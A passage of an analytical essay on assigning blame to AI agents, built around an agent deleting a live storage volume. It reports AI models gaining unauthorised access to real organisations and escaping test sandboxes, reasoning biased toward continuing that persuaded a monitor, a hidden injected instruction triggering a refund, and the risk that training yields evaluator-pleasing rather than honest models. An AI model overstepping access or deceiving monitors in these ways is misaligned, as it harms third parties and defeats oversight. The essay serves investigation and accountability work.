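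Using the agent's actual beliefs can also reward ignorance when the agent is unaware of a possibility. Suppose A knows that the volume is live but has never considered that deleting it could destroy the backups too. It expects the company to recover everything, so its degree of blame for the loss is 0. If it had assigned that possibility a probability of 0.1, its degree of blame would have been 0.1 × 0.75 = 0.075. The agent that knows more gets more blame for the same deletion, so a developer could lower its agents' degrees of blame by telling them less.

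*Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance* uses an objective standard to prevent this kind of evasion by the people and firms that build, deploy or maintain an agent. Each party is answerable for the harms that a reasonably informed actor in its role should have anticipated, so it gains nothing by keeping incomplete documentation. The test treats a harm as either foreseeable or not, so if a 20% chance of losing the records counts as foreseeable, raising it to 90% does not change the result.

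### Blaming the failure to check

We might avoid choosing a standard by blaming A for an earlier mistake, failing to check whether the volume was live. Strong internalists use this method when they trace ignorance to a benighting act. To test it, we give A another option in the example, which is to check the volume and delete it only if it isn't live.

A estimates that deleting without checking leads to a loss with probability 0.2, and that checking first and sparing a live volume leads to a loss with probability 0.1, because B might still delete the volume. The difference is 0.1, so A's degree of blameworthiness is the same as before. The degree of blame and Beckers's degree also stay at 0.15 and 0.2, respectively. Checking helps only if the volume is live, and A still believes that it probably isn't.

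The option of checking does weaken one excuse, the cost of holding back. If holding back costs 2 units more than deleting and N is 10, A's degree of blameworthiness without that option is 0.08. Suppose a check costs 0.1 units. A then incurs the extra 2 units only if the volume turns out to be live, so the expected extra cost is 0.1 + 0.2 × 2 = 0.5 units, and the degree of blameworthiness rises to 0.095. But on A's own beliefs it can't rise above 0.1.

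If A had been certain that the volume wasn't live, A's degree of blame for not checking would be 0. To blame A, we would have to say that it should have been less certain, so we would still need a standard for what A should have believed.

Tracing works if the agent's beliefs were better at the earlier time. Before his first drink, the driver may have known that he would be driving home and that alcohol would affect his judgment. Similarly, suppose software agent A read the label at the start of a long job and gave the volume a 90% chance of being live, but later left the label out when it summarised its notes to save space. We can grade the summary by what A believed when it wrote it. If A thought there was a 10% chance that the omission would lead it to delete the volume, the omission raised the probability of a loss by 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.045. We need no outside standard to assign this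 grade, but it is low because the loss was still far from certain when A made the mistake.

### Objective standards in law

The law often asks what a reasonable person would have done rather than what someone was thinking. In one of Halpern's examples, a pedestrian who is crossing legally jumps out of the way of a car and injures a bystander. The pedestrian isn't liable, because a reasonable person would have jumped too.

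In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, the legal scholars Ayres and Balkin (2024) propose objective standards for AI. They argue that current AI agents don't have intentions in the way humans do, so laws that depend on intention could leave nobody liable for the harm these agents cause. They recommend that the law presume an AI program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions. Where a human would be liable only for acting knowingly or recklessly, Ayres and Balkin would require the people who design, maintain and deploy an AI program to take reasonable care.

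Ayres and Balkin also answer the argument from fairness. They say the best reasons for judging people by their actual state of mind are to protect their liberty and to avoid discouraging innocent behaviour. In *Counterman v. Colorado*, for example, the US Supreme Court required prosecutors in online threat cases to show that the defendant understood the threatening effect of their words, because a stricter rule could discourage lawful speech. Ayres and Balkin argue that AI programs have no such liberty to protect. This is a good reason not to let A's ignorance excuse the company, although a strict standard could still discourage people from building useful agents.

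Under their proposal, the people and companies behind the AI have to meet the standard, and they can't reduce their duty of care by replacing a human with a machine. If a human administrator would have had to consider the "production" label, the company still has that duty when it gives the job to A.

Gervais and Nay (2026), in *The Phantom Agent*, are readier to treat an AI system's conduct as intentional. They cite experiments in which autonomous agents persisted in their goals and formed new strategies, and propose factors for deciding when a particular legal rule should treat such conduct as intentional. Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Operational Agency*, use observable features of a system as evidence of human fault. For example, they use the system's ability to predict consequences as a proxy for foresight, and its safety architecture as a proxy for the standard of care. Neither proposal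 makes the AI system a legal person.

A more basic objection is that beliefs may be the wrong thing to standardise. Ayres and Balkin themselves compare a language model that defames someone to a badly designed product rather than a careless journalist, because the model doesn't research a topic and investigate sources as a journalist should. *Acting with AI* (2026) likewise proposes judging developers by whether they built in specific features, such as confirmation steps and logs that can show when an agent departed from its task. An auditor can check for those features without knowing A's beliefs. But the lack of a confirmation step is evidence about a different action, the developer's decision to release A without one, so we can't use it to work out what probability to put into A's grade.

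### Choosing a standard for agent A

To grade A's own action, we still need a probability. We could use the one that a reasonable person or a comparable AI system would assign, or derive one from the information available to A.

The reasonable person standard is the most familiar, and it fits the principle that a company shouldn't gain by replacing a human. But people and software notice different things. An administrator who has worked at the company for years may know which volumes matter without reading any labels, while an agent can read thousands of labels in the time a person takes to read one. The standard could therefore be too strict for A in one respect and too lenient in another.

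Using the beliefs a comparable system would have had seems fairer to the agent. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) considers adapting a rule from American agency law that requires the care "normally exercised by agents in similar circumstances" and takes into account any special skills or knowledge. An agent built for storage maintenance would have to meet a higher standard than a general-purpose agent would. The paper objects that this could discourage well-resourced developers, such as OpenAI and Google, from building specialised agents, and leave the work to companies whose agents are less safe.

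Comparable systems may also share A's fault. If most maintenance agents ignored labels, A's mistake would be normal. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* expects developers to defend themselves by pointing to accepted industry practice, but adds that the practice must stand up to "logical scrutiny". Even without a shared fault, we would have to decide how to combine the systems' beliefs. Suppose seven of ten comparable agents take the label into account and put the probability at 0.9, while the other three put it at 0.2. The average is 0.69, which gives A a degree of blame of about 0.52. Using the majority's belief instead gives a degree of blame of 0.675.

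The information available to A is easier to establish, because investigators can look for the label in the records of the job. The difficulty is deciding how far A should have searched. A label attached to the volume is different from a warning deep in the cloud provider's documentation. One reasonable limit is to include anything that A could have found at a cost that was small compared with the expected benefit of looking. By A's own estimate, a check would have lowered the probability of a loss by 0.1. If the records were worth 1,000 units, a check was worth up to 100 units. (This limit fails if A was certain that the volume was dead, because a check would then have seemed worthless, so we would need to use a typical estimate instead.)

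For the deletion, the available information seems the best of the three, as long as it serves as a minimum. If an engineer had told A that the volume was live, A shouldn't get a lower grade because the label left some doubt. A's grade on its actual beliefs is also worth reporting. A's degree of blameworthiness is 0.1 on its actual beliefs and 0.45 on the available information, so the company should probably first fix how A uses labels. If both were 0.45, A would have deleted the volume despite recognising the danger, and making the label more prominent would be unlikely to help.

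## How to find out what an AI agent believed

To grade agent A on its actual beliefs, we need two numbers: q, the probability A gave to the volume being live, and p, the probability it gave to B deleting it. So far we have simply assumed that they were 0.2 and 0.5. In a real investigation, A may never have written down a probability for anything. If A was unsure how deletion works, we also need the probability it gave to each causal model. And all of these must be the probabilities A held when it acted, before it learned of the loss. (Standard beliefs need less of this evidence, since they depend on what A should have believed.)

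### Whether AI agents have beliefs

It's controversial whether AI agents have beliefs to measure. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) notes that philosophers usually treat belief as an attitude towards a proposition, but disagree about what it takes to have that attitude. Representationalists look for an internal state that represents the proposition, while dispositionalists look at whether the agent behaves as a believer would. Other researchers worry that saying AI systems have beliefs treats them too much like people.

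*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) defines belief in a way that suits the grading formulas. It describes an agent's decisions with a structural causal model and defines a belief as any probability we can derive from that model. The model only has to track what the agent does, and may look nothing like the agent's internal workings. For example, a bear hibernates as if it believed that cold weather makes food scarce.

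As-if beliefs can be too easy to attribute. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) points out that the statistician Leonard Savage's method of deriving beliefs from choices can assign beliefs even to an agent that acts purely at random. So before we say that A gave the volume a 20% chance of being live, we should check that this number also predicts what A does in situations we didn't use to estimate it. If A's statements, internal activity and choices all imply very different numbers, there may be no single q to find.

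### What a capable agent must have learned

Some formal results support looking for a causal model inside a capable agent. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves that if an agent keeps choosing well after many kinds of change to its environment, we can reconstruct a causal model of the environment from its choices. The method mixes changes in varying proportions and finds the proportions at which the agent's best decision switches. Those switching points determine the probabilities in the model. The reconstruction is exact if the agent always chooses optimally, and for small shortfalls the error grows in proportion.

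The theorem assumes that we know what the agent is trying to achieve and that the best decision depends on the state of the environment. It also excludes a few finely tuned environments. The most restrictive assumption is that the agent's decision doesn't affect the environment, as when a program labels a photograph. Deleting a volume obviously does. (Friedl and colleagues cite a partial extension to such decisions by Ceriscioli and Mohan.)

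Richens, Abel and colleagues do allow the agent to change its environment. Their agent pursues goals made up of as many as n subgoals, and its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times that of the best possible agent. If P is the true probability that an action leads from one state to another, we can recover an estimate of P from the agent's policy with an error of at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

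Suppose P is 0.2 and δ is 0.1. If the agent can handle goals with ten subgoals, the error could be as large as 0.2, which makes the estimate almost useless. The error is guaranteed to be below 0.05 only if the agent can handle goals with about 144 subgoals. An agent that only has to achieve goals on its next move need not have learned any of these probabilities.

The guarantee can be too pessimistic. In a simulated environment with 20 states and 5 actions, the researchers recovered the probabilities with a low average error, even though the agents failed completely at some goals.

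None of this gives us q. The theorem assumes that the agent can see the full state of its environment, in which case A would have known whether the volume was live. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to less general agents and to agents that can't see the full state. But these theorems assume an agent that performs well, so the probabilities they recover are roughly true, whereas we are grading A because it may have been wrong. Richens and colleagues offer a variant that recovers the agent's own model, true or not, if its behaviour is close to optimal according to that model. They also caution that an agent may not use the model encoded in its policy for planning, and that their theorem doesn't establish what the agent knows.

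### What information the agent had

The best place to start is a complete copy of A's input when it sent the deletion request, including instructions, files, tool results, messages and A's own notes. A had access to the "production" label if it was in that input, but may have lost access if it read the label an hour earlier and then dropped it from its notes. Any entries about B, such as a message, a schedule or a request waiting in a queue, are useful for p.

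An agent may have information without using it. Engineers can test whether the label mattered by replaying the job from just before the deletion, with the label removed or changed to "scratch". If A deletes the volume equally often in every version, the label probably had no effect on its choice. *Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance* recommends this kind of counterfactual replay, along with execution traces and records of tool use and each component's permissions.

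If A deletes the volume in 20 of 100 replays, the resulting 0.2 is the probability that A deletes it, not the value of q, which could be 0.01 or 0.9.

The input also omits whatever A learned in training. A might know from a cloud provider's documentation that wiping a volume deletes its backups, even if that documentation isn't in the log. Asking a fresh copy of the same model can show that A could have recalled this, but not that A did recall it during the job.

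### What the agent wrote before acting

Many agents write out their reasoning before they act. If A wrote "this looks like an old test volume, but it could be live", it had at least considered the danger, and q was probably above 0. The text was written before the loss, so hindsight can't have influenced it.

If the reasoning doesn't mention a danger, that is weaker evidence that A never considered it, because agents may not write down everything that affects their choices. They also may not act for the reasons they do write down. An agent already inclined to finish a job may produce whatever argument lets it continue. noze's *Anthropic corrects the diagnosis on its cyber incidents* reports that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, found biased reasoning when it reassessed several security incidents, and that a model's own reasoning had persuaded an automated monitor.

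Engineers can test whether A's written conclusion influenced its action by editing the conclusion and letting the run continue. If they change "probably an old test volume" to "probably a live volume" and A still deletes the volume, the original sentence is poor evidence of why A acted, though it may still report a belief. If A stops, the sentence had some influence. Repeating the test with several wordings is useful because an abrupt contradiction in A's own notes might make it stop for some other reason.

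### Asking the agent

The PocketOS coding agent described its guess only after the deletion, when the founder asked for an explanation. By then it had information it lacked before the deletion, and a plausible explanation would read much the same whether or not it described what the agent had believed when it acted.

A better method is to copy the run as it stood just before the deletion and ask the copy how likely the volume is to be live. But asking a question can create the belief it is supposed to measure. If A never considered the backups, asking how likely they are to be destroyed makes the copy consider them. Investigators should therefore first ask an open question, such as what the deletion might affect, and then use separate copies to ask about particular dangers.

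To estimate q, we have to ask A for a probability rather than a yes or no. Friedl and colleagues define an honest answer as the one the agent considers most probable. Asked whether the volume is live, an honest A should therefore answer no whether q is 0.01, 0.2 or 0.49.

Forecasters have long used scoring rules that reward people for reporting the probabilities they actually hold. Suppose A reports a probability r and loses (1 − r)² points if the volume is live and r² points if it isn't. If q is 0.2, A expects to lose 0.16 points by reporting 0.2, compared with 0.20 by reporting 0 and 0.25 by reporting 0.5. This works only if A is trying to keep its points. Scoring rules take the agent's goals as given, but training changes them.

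#### Can training make an agent honest?

Friedl and colleagues study a version of this problem called eliciting latent knowledge, which is the problem of training an AI system to report its beliefs honestly, even about facts its developers can't observe. They consider an agent that answers questions and gets feedback from an evaluator. During training, an agent that answers honestly may earn exactly the same rewards as one that predicts the evaluator's opinion. They call the second kind of agent an evaluation simulator.

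One of their examples is an agent that learns to judge whether computer code is correct. A human engineer labels the training examples, all correctly. The agent could learn to recognise correct code or to predict the engineer's label. We would see the difference only when it meets code with a fault too subtle for the engineer to find.

The impossibility theorem makes these assumptions:

- The training reward matches the evaluator's best guess about the answer.
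- The evaluator makes no mistakes during training but would make some in another situation.
- The training method is indifferent between agents that perform optimally in all the training situations.

Under these conditions, training may produce an evaluation simulator instead of an honest agent. If the evaluator makes mistakes during training and the agent can learn to predict them, every agent that performs optimally is an evaluation simulator.

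The main theorem rules out a guarantee of honesty, but it doesn't show that a given agent is dishonest or how often training goes wrong. It still allows methods that favour honest agents over simulators on some basis other than their answers, and Friedl and colleagues suggest feedback from tools that read an agent's internal activity. Checking the facts is enough if an agent is capable enough and has the observations it needs to identify the right answer, because its honest answers are then the same as the true ones.

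That last result doesn't help us with A, whose best guess may have been honest but wrong. And when we ask A what it believed, we can't observe the belief itself to check its answer. Developers can reward only the explanations of past actions that seem right to a reviewer, so an agent could learn to give the explanation the reviewer expects.

We can at least test whether A's stated probabilities carry information by asking it about many volumes whose status we know. If about 20% of the volumes it rates at 0.2 are live, its estimates are well calibrated in that range. But A could give well-calibrated answers when asked and still ignore those probabilities when it deletes volumes.

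### Reading the agent's internal activity

A language model calculates its output through layers of numbers called activations. Researchers can train a small program, called a probe, to read a fact from them. Richens and colleagues cite well-known work in which probes recovered the state of the board from a model that had learned to play a game. To build a probe for A, engineers would record A's activations while it handled volumes already known to be live or not, then train the probe to tell the two groups apart.

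Such a probe can pick up a belief that A never put into words. But a successful reading shows only that the activations contain information about the volume, not that A used it. The probe might also combine clues that A never combined. Richens and colleagues point out that this makes it unclear whether the model of the world is in the agent, in the probe or in the two together. A probe may also need retraining if the agent or its environment changes, so a reading from an updated version of A could mislead us about the version that deleted the volume.

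Volumes with misleading labels are a useful check on a probe meant to track A's beliefs. If a label makes a live volume look dead, and A has no other information about the volume, the probe should report "dead". If it reports "live", it is using a clue that A may have ignored.

The next step is to alter the activations so that the probe's reading changes from "dead" to "live", and see whether A stops deleting. If it does, that is better evidence than the reading alone. Richens and colleagues warn that this sort of test is somewhat circular, because it relies on the agent adapting sensibly to the change, which comes close to assuming that the agent has a causal model.

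### Inferring beliefs from choices

We can infer A's beliefs from its choice only if we know what it wanted. Suppose the records are worth 1,000 units and, leaving aside the risk to them, holding back is 2 units worse than deleting. By A's estimate, deleting raises the probability of a loss by q(1 − p). If A cared about the records as much as the company does and chose the better option, q(1 − p) can't have been more than 0.002. With our assumed values of p and q, it is 0.1, so deleting would have meant an expected loss of 100 units to save 2. An agent with those beliefs would delete the volume only if it valued the records at 20 units or less.

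Even if we know what A wanted, we can't work out both q and p from a single choice. A limit of 0.002 is consistent with q = 0.002 and p = 0, which would mean A was almost sure the volume was dead. It is also consistent with q = 1 and p = 0.998, which would mean A knew the volume was live but was almost sure that B would delete it.

Replays can separate them. We could let a copy of A choose between a reward it gets if the volume is live and the same reward with a stated probability. If the copy chooses the first option when the stated probability is 0.15 and the second when it is 0.25, q is between those values. A second set of offers, about whether B will delete the volume if it is live, would bound p in the same way. The value of the records doesn't affect these choices because the reward is the same either way. Richens and colleagues use a similar idea in their proof, where an agent's choice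 between two incompatible goals reveals which it is more likely to achieve. However, A never receives such offers in its normal work, and might treat them as a puzzle unrelated to its job.

#### What even perfect observations leave open

Bellot and colleagues ask whether an observer can predict an AI agent's decision in a new environment. The observer knows how often each outcome follows each decision in a familiar environment, which is far better data than most investigators have. They also assume that the agent's beliefs about those outcomes are accurate, which they call grounding, and that it chooses whatever it expects to be best.

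One example is a medical AI that chooses between two treatments for a disease that blood pressure also affects. We want to know which it would choose if another drug fixed every patient's blood pressure at the high level. Two causal models fit all the observations equally well. Under one model, the first treatment would then succeed with probability 0.2 and the second with probability 0.8, so the AI should prefer the second. Under the other, the probabilities would be 0.8 and 0.4, so it should prefer the first. We can't tell from the AI's past behaviour which model it has learned.

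The observations narrow the possibilities a little. The second treatment's advantage, as the AI sees it, could be anywhere from −0.4 to 0.8, compared with −1 to 1 without any data. If the AI's beliefs about the familiar environment might be slightly inaccurate, the range widens to about −0.55 to 0.88. If the AI learns that something has changed but not how, past behaviour rules out neither treatment.

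Bellot and colleagues also measure how much harm an agent thinks it is doing, using the probability it gives to its decision leading to a bad outcome when a default decision would have led to a good one. Suppose we know that A gave a loss probability 0.2 if it deleted the volume and 0.1 if it held back. These two probabilities are enough to calculate A's degree of blameworthiness, leaving costs aside. But the probability A gave to destroying records that would otherwise have survived could be anywhere from 0.1 to 0.2. It would be 0.2 if A also thought that deleting had a 0.1 chance of saving records that would otherwise be lost, as the software patch could. The degree of blame depends on this probability, so calculating it requires evidence about A's causal model as well as its predictions.

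(These limits of 0.1 and 0.2 come from the standard bounds on two events. The formula that Bellot and colleagues print uses the probability of a good outcome where it needs the probability of a bad one. As printed, it gives a harm of 1 to a decision that always turns out well when the default would have too.)

### Whether the agent thought it was in a test

If A believed the whole job was a simulation, it would have expected to destroy no real records, even if the simulated volume was marked as live. Let s be the probability A gave to this, and let q now be the probability that the volume is live if the job is real. We then replace q with (1 − s)q in the formulas. If s is 0.5, this halves A's degrees of blame and blameworthiness.

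Developers met this problem in July 2026. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Claude breached three companies during security tests* (2026), OpenAI disclosed that some of its models had escaped a test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 runs of its own security evaluations and found that, in six of them, three Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations.

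The models had received false information. Anthropic had told them that they were in a simulation without internet access, but because of a misunderstanding with the company running the tests, they were connected to the internet. Seeing a realistic target need not have corrected the mistake, because security evaluations often include realistic details. Even so, the models did not all reach the same conclusions:

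| Model | What it concluded about the target | What happened next |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Opus 4.7, four runs involving one organisation | It was probably real, but in two runs the model decided that it was part of the exercise | The model continued |
| Mythos 5, one run | The systems it would reach belonged to the fictional company | Its actions affected 15 real systems |
| An internal research model, one run | It was real and had nothing to do with the exercise | The model stopped, after it had already gained access |

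*Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (Hamit, 2026) reports the third model's conclusion and Anthropic's description of the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. *How Anthropic's Claude AI 'gained unauthorised access' to 3 organisations* (Financial Express) quotes an Anthropic statement that the models did what the evaluation asked, in most cases with a false belief about whether the environment was real.

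The Opus 4.7 runs show why a single probability of being in a test isn't enough. A target can be real and still be part of an exercise if its owners have agreed to take part. According to the passages from Anthropic's post that Willison (2026) reproduces, the models falsely believed that everything they could reach was in scope. To grade an agent in this position, we need the probability it gave to the target being real and its owners not having agreed to take part. If it gave 0.9 to the target being real and, in that case, 0.8 to the owners having agreed, it gave 0.9 × (1 − 0.8) = 0.18 to attacking someone without permission.

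Opus 4.7's stated conclusion that the company was part of the exercise may not have controlled what it did. It gained access in all four runs, but Anthropic reports that conclusion in only two. If it acted without reaching that conclusion in the other two, the conclusion wasn't necessary for the action. The internal research model did stop when it decided that its target was real, but it was a different model in a different scenario, so this is at best weak evidence that Opus 4.7's conclusion affected its actions.

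Anthropic has since revised its account. According to noze, Anthropic's later assessment adds a fourth incident and contradicts its July explanation. If a model's reasoning was biased towards carrying on, its statement that the company must be part of the exercise is weak evidence that it assigned a low probability to causing harm. The statement is still evidence that the model considered the question, which an agent that simply trusted its prompt might never have done.

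Anthropic has signed an agreement with METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, for an independent investigation lasting at least eight weeks. METR will have access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents. These could provide a baseline, because they may show how often the same models decide that a target is part of an exercise when it really is, and what they do when they decide it isn't.

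Replays are less helpful for this belief than for q or p, because a replay is itself a test. An agent that recognises the test may act differently from one that thinks the consequences are real. Investigators can hide some of the clues that it is a test, but they can't safely make the consequences real.

### What an investigator should keep

Some of this evidence disappears unless someone saves it. Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude AI hacked three companies during cyber tests* (2026) reports that the earliest incidents dated from April, but Anthropic didn't begin reviewing the transcripts until July 23. Two of the organisations didn't know about the activity until Anthropic contacted them. A company that kept its agents' logs for only a month would have lost those from April before the review began.

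For the deletion, an investigator should secure the following:

- **The agent itself:** the exact version of the model behind A, its settings, its tools and its permissions. Without these, a replay tests a different agent.
- **A's full input at the moment of the request,** including its summarised notes and the earlier material it had dropped from them.
- **A's written reasoning and actions in order,** with times, so that nobody confuses what it wrote before the deletion with what it wrote afterwards.
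- **A saved state from just before the deletion,** from which engineers can run copies, ask them questions and change one detail at a time.
- **A's internal activity,** if the company or the model's developer can record it or reproduce it from the saved state.

The evidence for q is any information about the volume, such as its name, label, age and any remark by an engineer. Investigators should vary each of these in replays and compare the results with the probabilities that copies of A state. They should also save anything that suggested the job was a test, because a stated probability of 0.2 may or may not already account for that possibility.

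The investigator will probably have less evidence about p. It includes B's instructions, B's messages to A, B's past deletions and any of B's requests that A could see. Since p should be the probability that B deletes the volume if the volume is live, it also matters whether A thought B checked volumes before deleting them. If the copies give different answers for q or p, the investigator should keep all the answers, because their spread helps set the range of possible grades.

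If B appears nowhere in A's input or reasoning, A may never have thought about B. An agent that never considered a second deletion acted as though p were 0, so investigators shouldn't set p to 0.5 just because it seems neutral. Using 0 instead of 0.5 raises A's degree of blame from 0.15 to 0.2 and its degree of blameworthiness from 0.1 to 0.2.

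## How to grade when the record and the beliefs are incomplete

Suppose the company has lost agent B's log. It knows that the storage volume was live, that agent A deleted it and that the records are gone, but it doesn't know whether B also sent a deletion request. A's degree of responsibility is 1/2 if B sent one and 1 if not. An investigator who thinks the two cases are equally likely can report an expected degree of 0.75.

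A's degrees of blame and blameworthiness depend on p, the probability that A assigned to B deleting the volume, not on the investigator's 50%. They therefore stay the same when B's log disappears.

### Inferring the missing context

*Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic, 2022) represents a whole run by several agents as a structural causal model. In these processes, agents act over a series of steps and each sees only part of the situation. At every step, the model has variables for the state of the world and for each agent's observation, action and "information state", which is everything the agent bases its decision on. Each variable depends on earlier ones and on a noise variable that represents chance. The noise variables make up the context, so we need their values to work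 out what would have happened if an agent had acted differently.

Logs don't record noise. Triantafyllou and Radanovic (2023), in *Towards Computationally Efficient Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable MDPs*, therefore work backwards from the run:

1. Find how probable each context is, given the recorded states and actions.
2. Draw a sample of contexts from that distribution.
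3. Compute every agent's degree of responsibility in each sampled context.
4. Average the results.

The calculation for B's missing log has the same form, with only two contexts to average.

The first step needs an assumption that can't be checked against any log. Suppose deletion requests fail at random 5% of the time and archiving requests 10% of the time. A's deletion went through, and we want the chance that an archiving request would have failed at that moment. If one network fault causes both kinds of failure, the chance is about 5%. If archiving fails only when deletion works, it is about 11%. Both models match every observed failure rate. Triantafyllou and his co-authors use a class of models called Gumbel-Max, which rules out one kind of counterintuitive answer, but they acknowledge that the choice of model can significantly affect causal claims.

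#### Which actions count as causes

The 2022 paper also proposes a new test of causation. The test starts with a smallest set of actions that, if changed, would have prevented the outcome. An action in the set is part of the cause if the agent would still have been in the same information state when it came to act. Otherwise the action is only a contingency.

In one example, an assassin has two chances to poison a victim's water and always does so unless it is already poisoned. He poisons it at the first chance and leaves it alone at the second. To save the victim, we have to change what he does both times, so his later restraint is part of the cause under the but-for test. It isn't under the new test, because if he hadn't poisoned the water the first time, he would have found it clean at the second chance and been in a different information state.

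An agent's degree of responsibility is then m/k, where k is the total number of actions in the cause and the contingency, and m is the number of the agent's own actions in the cause. If several sets qualify, we take the highest value. A and B each get 1/2 for their deletions, as before. The assassin also gets 1/2, but an assassin who would have given up after the first attempt gets 1. Triantafyllou and colleagues object to assigning less responsibility to the more persistent assassin, and propose alternative formulas that give both assassins 1 by leaving an agent's own contingency actions out of k.

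The definitions were tested on a team card game called Goofspiel. Even a five-round game that ended in a draw had 19 minimal sets of changes that would each have turned it into a win. Correcting the results of the but-for and modified Halpern–Pearl tests to fit the new requirements changed the players' degrees of responsibility. The largest total change was between 50% and 112%, depending on the formula.

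#### How well sampling works

Triantafyllou and Radanovic search for causes by building sets of changed actions, one change at a time. For each change, they choose a time step, an agent and an alternative action, then either test the set or add another change. Once a set changes the outcome, they skip every larger set that contains it. They use Monte Carlo tree search to focus mostly on branches that have already given high degrees of responsibility or brought the losing team closer to winning.

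When the context was known, the search found the exact degrees within 420,000 simulated steps in a version of the card game Euchre with ten cards per player, whereas checking everything could take more than 10 billion.

Results were worse when the researchers inferred the context from ten samples. In more than 75% of runs, the larger of the two players' errors was at most 0.25. In the best case, nine-card Goofspiel, it was at most 0.15 in 86% of runs. An error of 0.25 equals the difference in responsibility between being one of two sufficient causes and being one of four. More computing wouldn't remove such errors, because the same record can fit contexts in which the players deserve different grades. The researchers also knew every player's policy, which an investigator of a real incident usually doesn't.

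### Finding the decisive step

Research on failures of language-model agents usually has a simpler aim, which is to find where the run went wrong. *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines a decisive error as an action whose correction would have turned failure into success, and the root cause as the earliest such error. A decisive error is therefore a but-for cause, and neither deletion was one. To allow for errors that combine, *DCFA* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) selects the step whose correction would reduce the failure most. That doesn't help with the deletions either, because correcting only one saves nothing.

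*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When* (2025) introduced Who&When, the standard benchmark, in which people labelled the responsible agent and the decisive step in failures from 127 systems. *Knowledge-Based Zero-Replay Debugging of Multi-Agent LLM Traces* (2026) reports that it contains 126 runs of algorithm-generated systems, averaging 8.7 steps, and 58 runs of hand-crafted systems, averaging 51.6. The best original method identified the responsible agent 53.5% of the time but the decisive step only 14.2%.

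Later methods do better. Ma, Zhu and colleagues estimate causal links from the logs and report step accuracy of up to 36.2% (*Automatic Failure Attribution and Critical Step Prediction Method for Multi-Agent Systems*, 2025). Wang, Wu and colleagues arrange each log as a graph of subtasks, agents and steps. *DeFA* (2026) connects each step to its sources and later effects.

| Method | Failed runs | Correct step |
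| --- | --- | --- |
| Best original method | Who&When | 14.2% |
| Wang, Wu and colleagues | Who&When, hand-crafted systems | 29.3% |
| Wang, Wu and colleagues | Who&When, algorithm-generated systems | 52.0% |
| *DeFA* | Who&When | 52.7% |
| *DeFA* | Who&When Pro, text only | 80.3% |

The last row comes from *Who&When Pro*, a benchmark with a different kind of label. It replays the start of a successful run and then inserts one error. According to *ReCast* (2026), the benchmark keeps only the errors that turn success into failure, so every run has a known cause. That makes the labels more trustworthy, but a natural failure may have several causes, or none that is decisive alone. An investigator therefore can't use 80% accuracy on inserted errors to judge how far to trust the same method on the lost records.

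#### Why the methods make mistakes

Incomplete logs are one reason it is hard to find the step that caused a failure. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) collected 220 failed runs, including what the agents received as well as what they wrote. Its method found the right step 30.3% of the time with the full record, and about 17% of the time without the inputs and the description of the system. Letting the method also rerun the system from suspect steps raised accuracy only from 30.3% to 33.3%.

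According to *DCFA*, leading methods on Who&When also do worse on longer runs, averaging about 15% on runs of ten steps and almost 0% on runs approaching 100 steps.

The labels are also uncertain. In *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), three annotators looked for steps that caused failures. All three agreed on only 16.2% of the steps that any of them marked, and 56.1% were marked by just one. *DoVer* (2025) points out that a run may contain several attempts at a task, each with its own decisive error.

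Some disagreements are about responsibility rather than fact. Suppose one agent invents a figure and a second agent, whose job is to check it, lets it through. Correcting either error would have saved the run, so both are but-for causes with degree 1. Someone following the earliest-error rule would pick the invention, whereas Chen and colleagues pick the failed check because the run could still have recovered until then. An investigator computing degrees of responsibility should keep both steps, even if a benchmark's rule would leave only one.

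### Comparing replays

*Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) goes beyond reading the log by rerunning the agent from a step many times, with the same model making that decision again each time. It then compares how often the bad outcome occurs in these reruns with what happened in the original run, and gives a confidence interval for the difference.

Redoing an early step also redoes every later one, so even an irrelevant early step can seem to matter. Shah therefore chooses the last step at which deciding again still makes a clear difference. In his example, a customer-support agent reads a message containing a hidden instruction, decides to give a refund and then issues it. The decision is the last step at which the refund could be avoided, because issuing it only carries out the decision.

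If two errors cause harm only together, testing them one at a time can make each look fully responsible or make both look irrelevant. Shah uses the Shapley value to divide the effect between the errors. In an artificial model where the two shares should have added up to 0.91, the method gave 0.44 and 0.45. Shah has validated the method only on artificial models.

Letting the agent decide again can be the wrong comparison for grading responsibility. If A deletes the volume in every replay, its step has no measured effect, even if B didn't delete anything and A alone destroyed the records. Grading this way would clear the agents that most predictably cause harm. We should instead force A not to delete the volume and see whether the records survive, which Shah's tool also allows.

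A replay is also useful only if it starts from the right state. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, saved 24 states of a test environment in which tools failed at random. The restored copies always agreed with one another, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The saved states had left out the random number generator's position in its sequence, and restoring that position removed every difference.

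The test used no language model and the final score never changed, so it doesn't show that such errors alter an agent's choices. But it does show that agreement between copies isn't enough to establish that a replay matches the original run. Pakhomov and Nijkamp recommend checking an unedited replay against the original run before changing anything, and they found no report of such a check for any earlier replay method.

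### When statistics leave the answer open

Even perfect statistics may not determine a grade. In the insecticide case, Joe's degree of blame after his neighbour caught a cold was 1/3 only if spraying protects nobody. Here are two ways in which 100 neighbours could produce the same risks, 30% with spraying and 20% without:

| Type of neighbour | Spraying protects nobody | Spraying protects 20 people |
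| --- | --- | --- |
| Catches a cold either way | 20 | 0 |
| Catches a cold only if Joe sprays | 10 | 30 |
| Catches a cold only if Joe doesn't spray | 0 | 20 |
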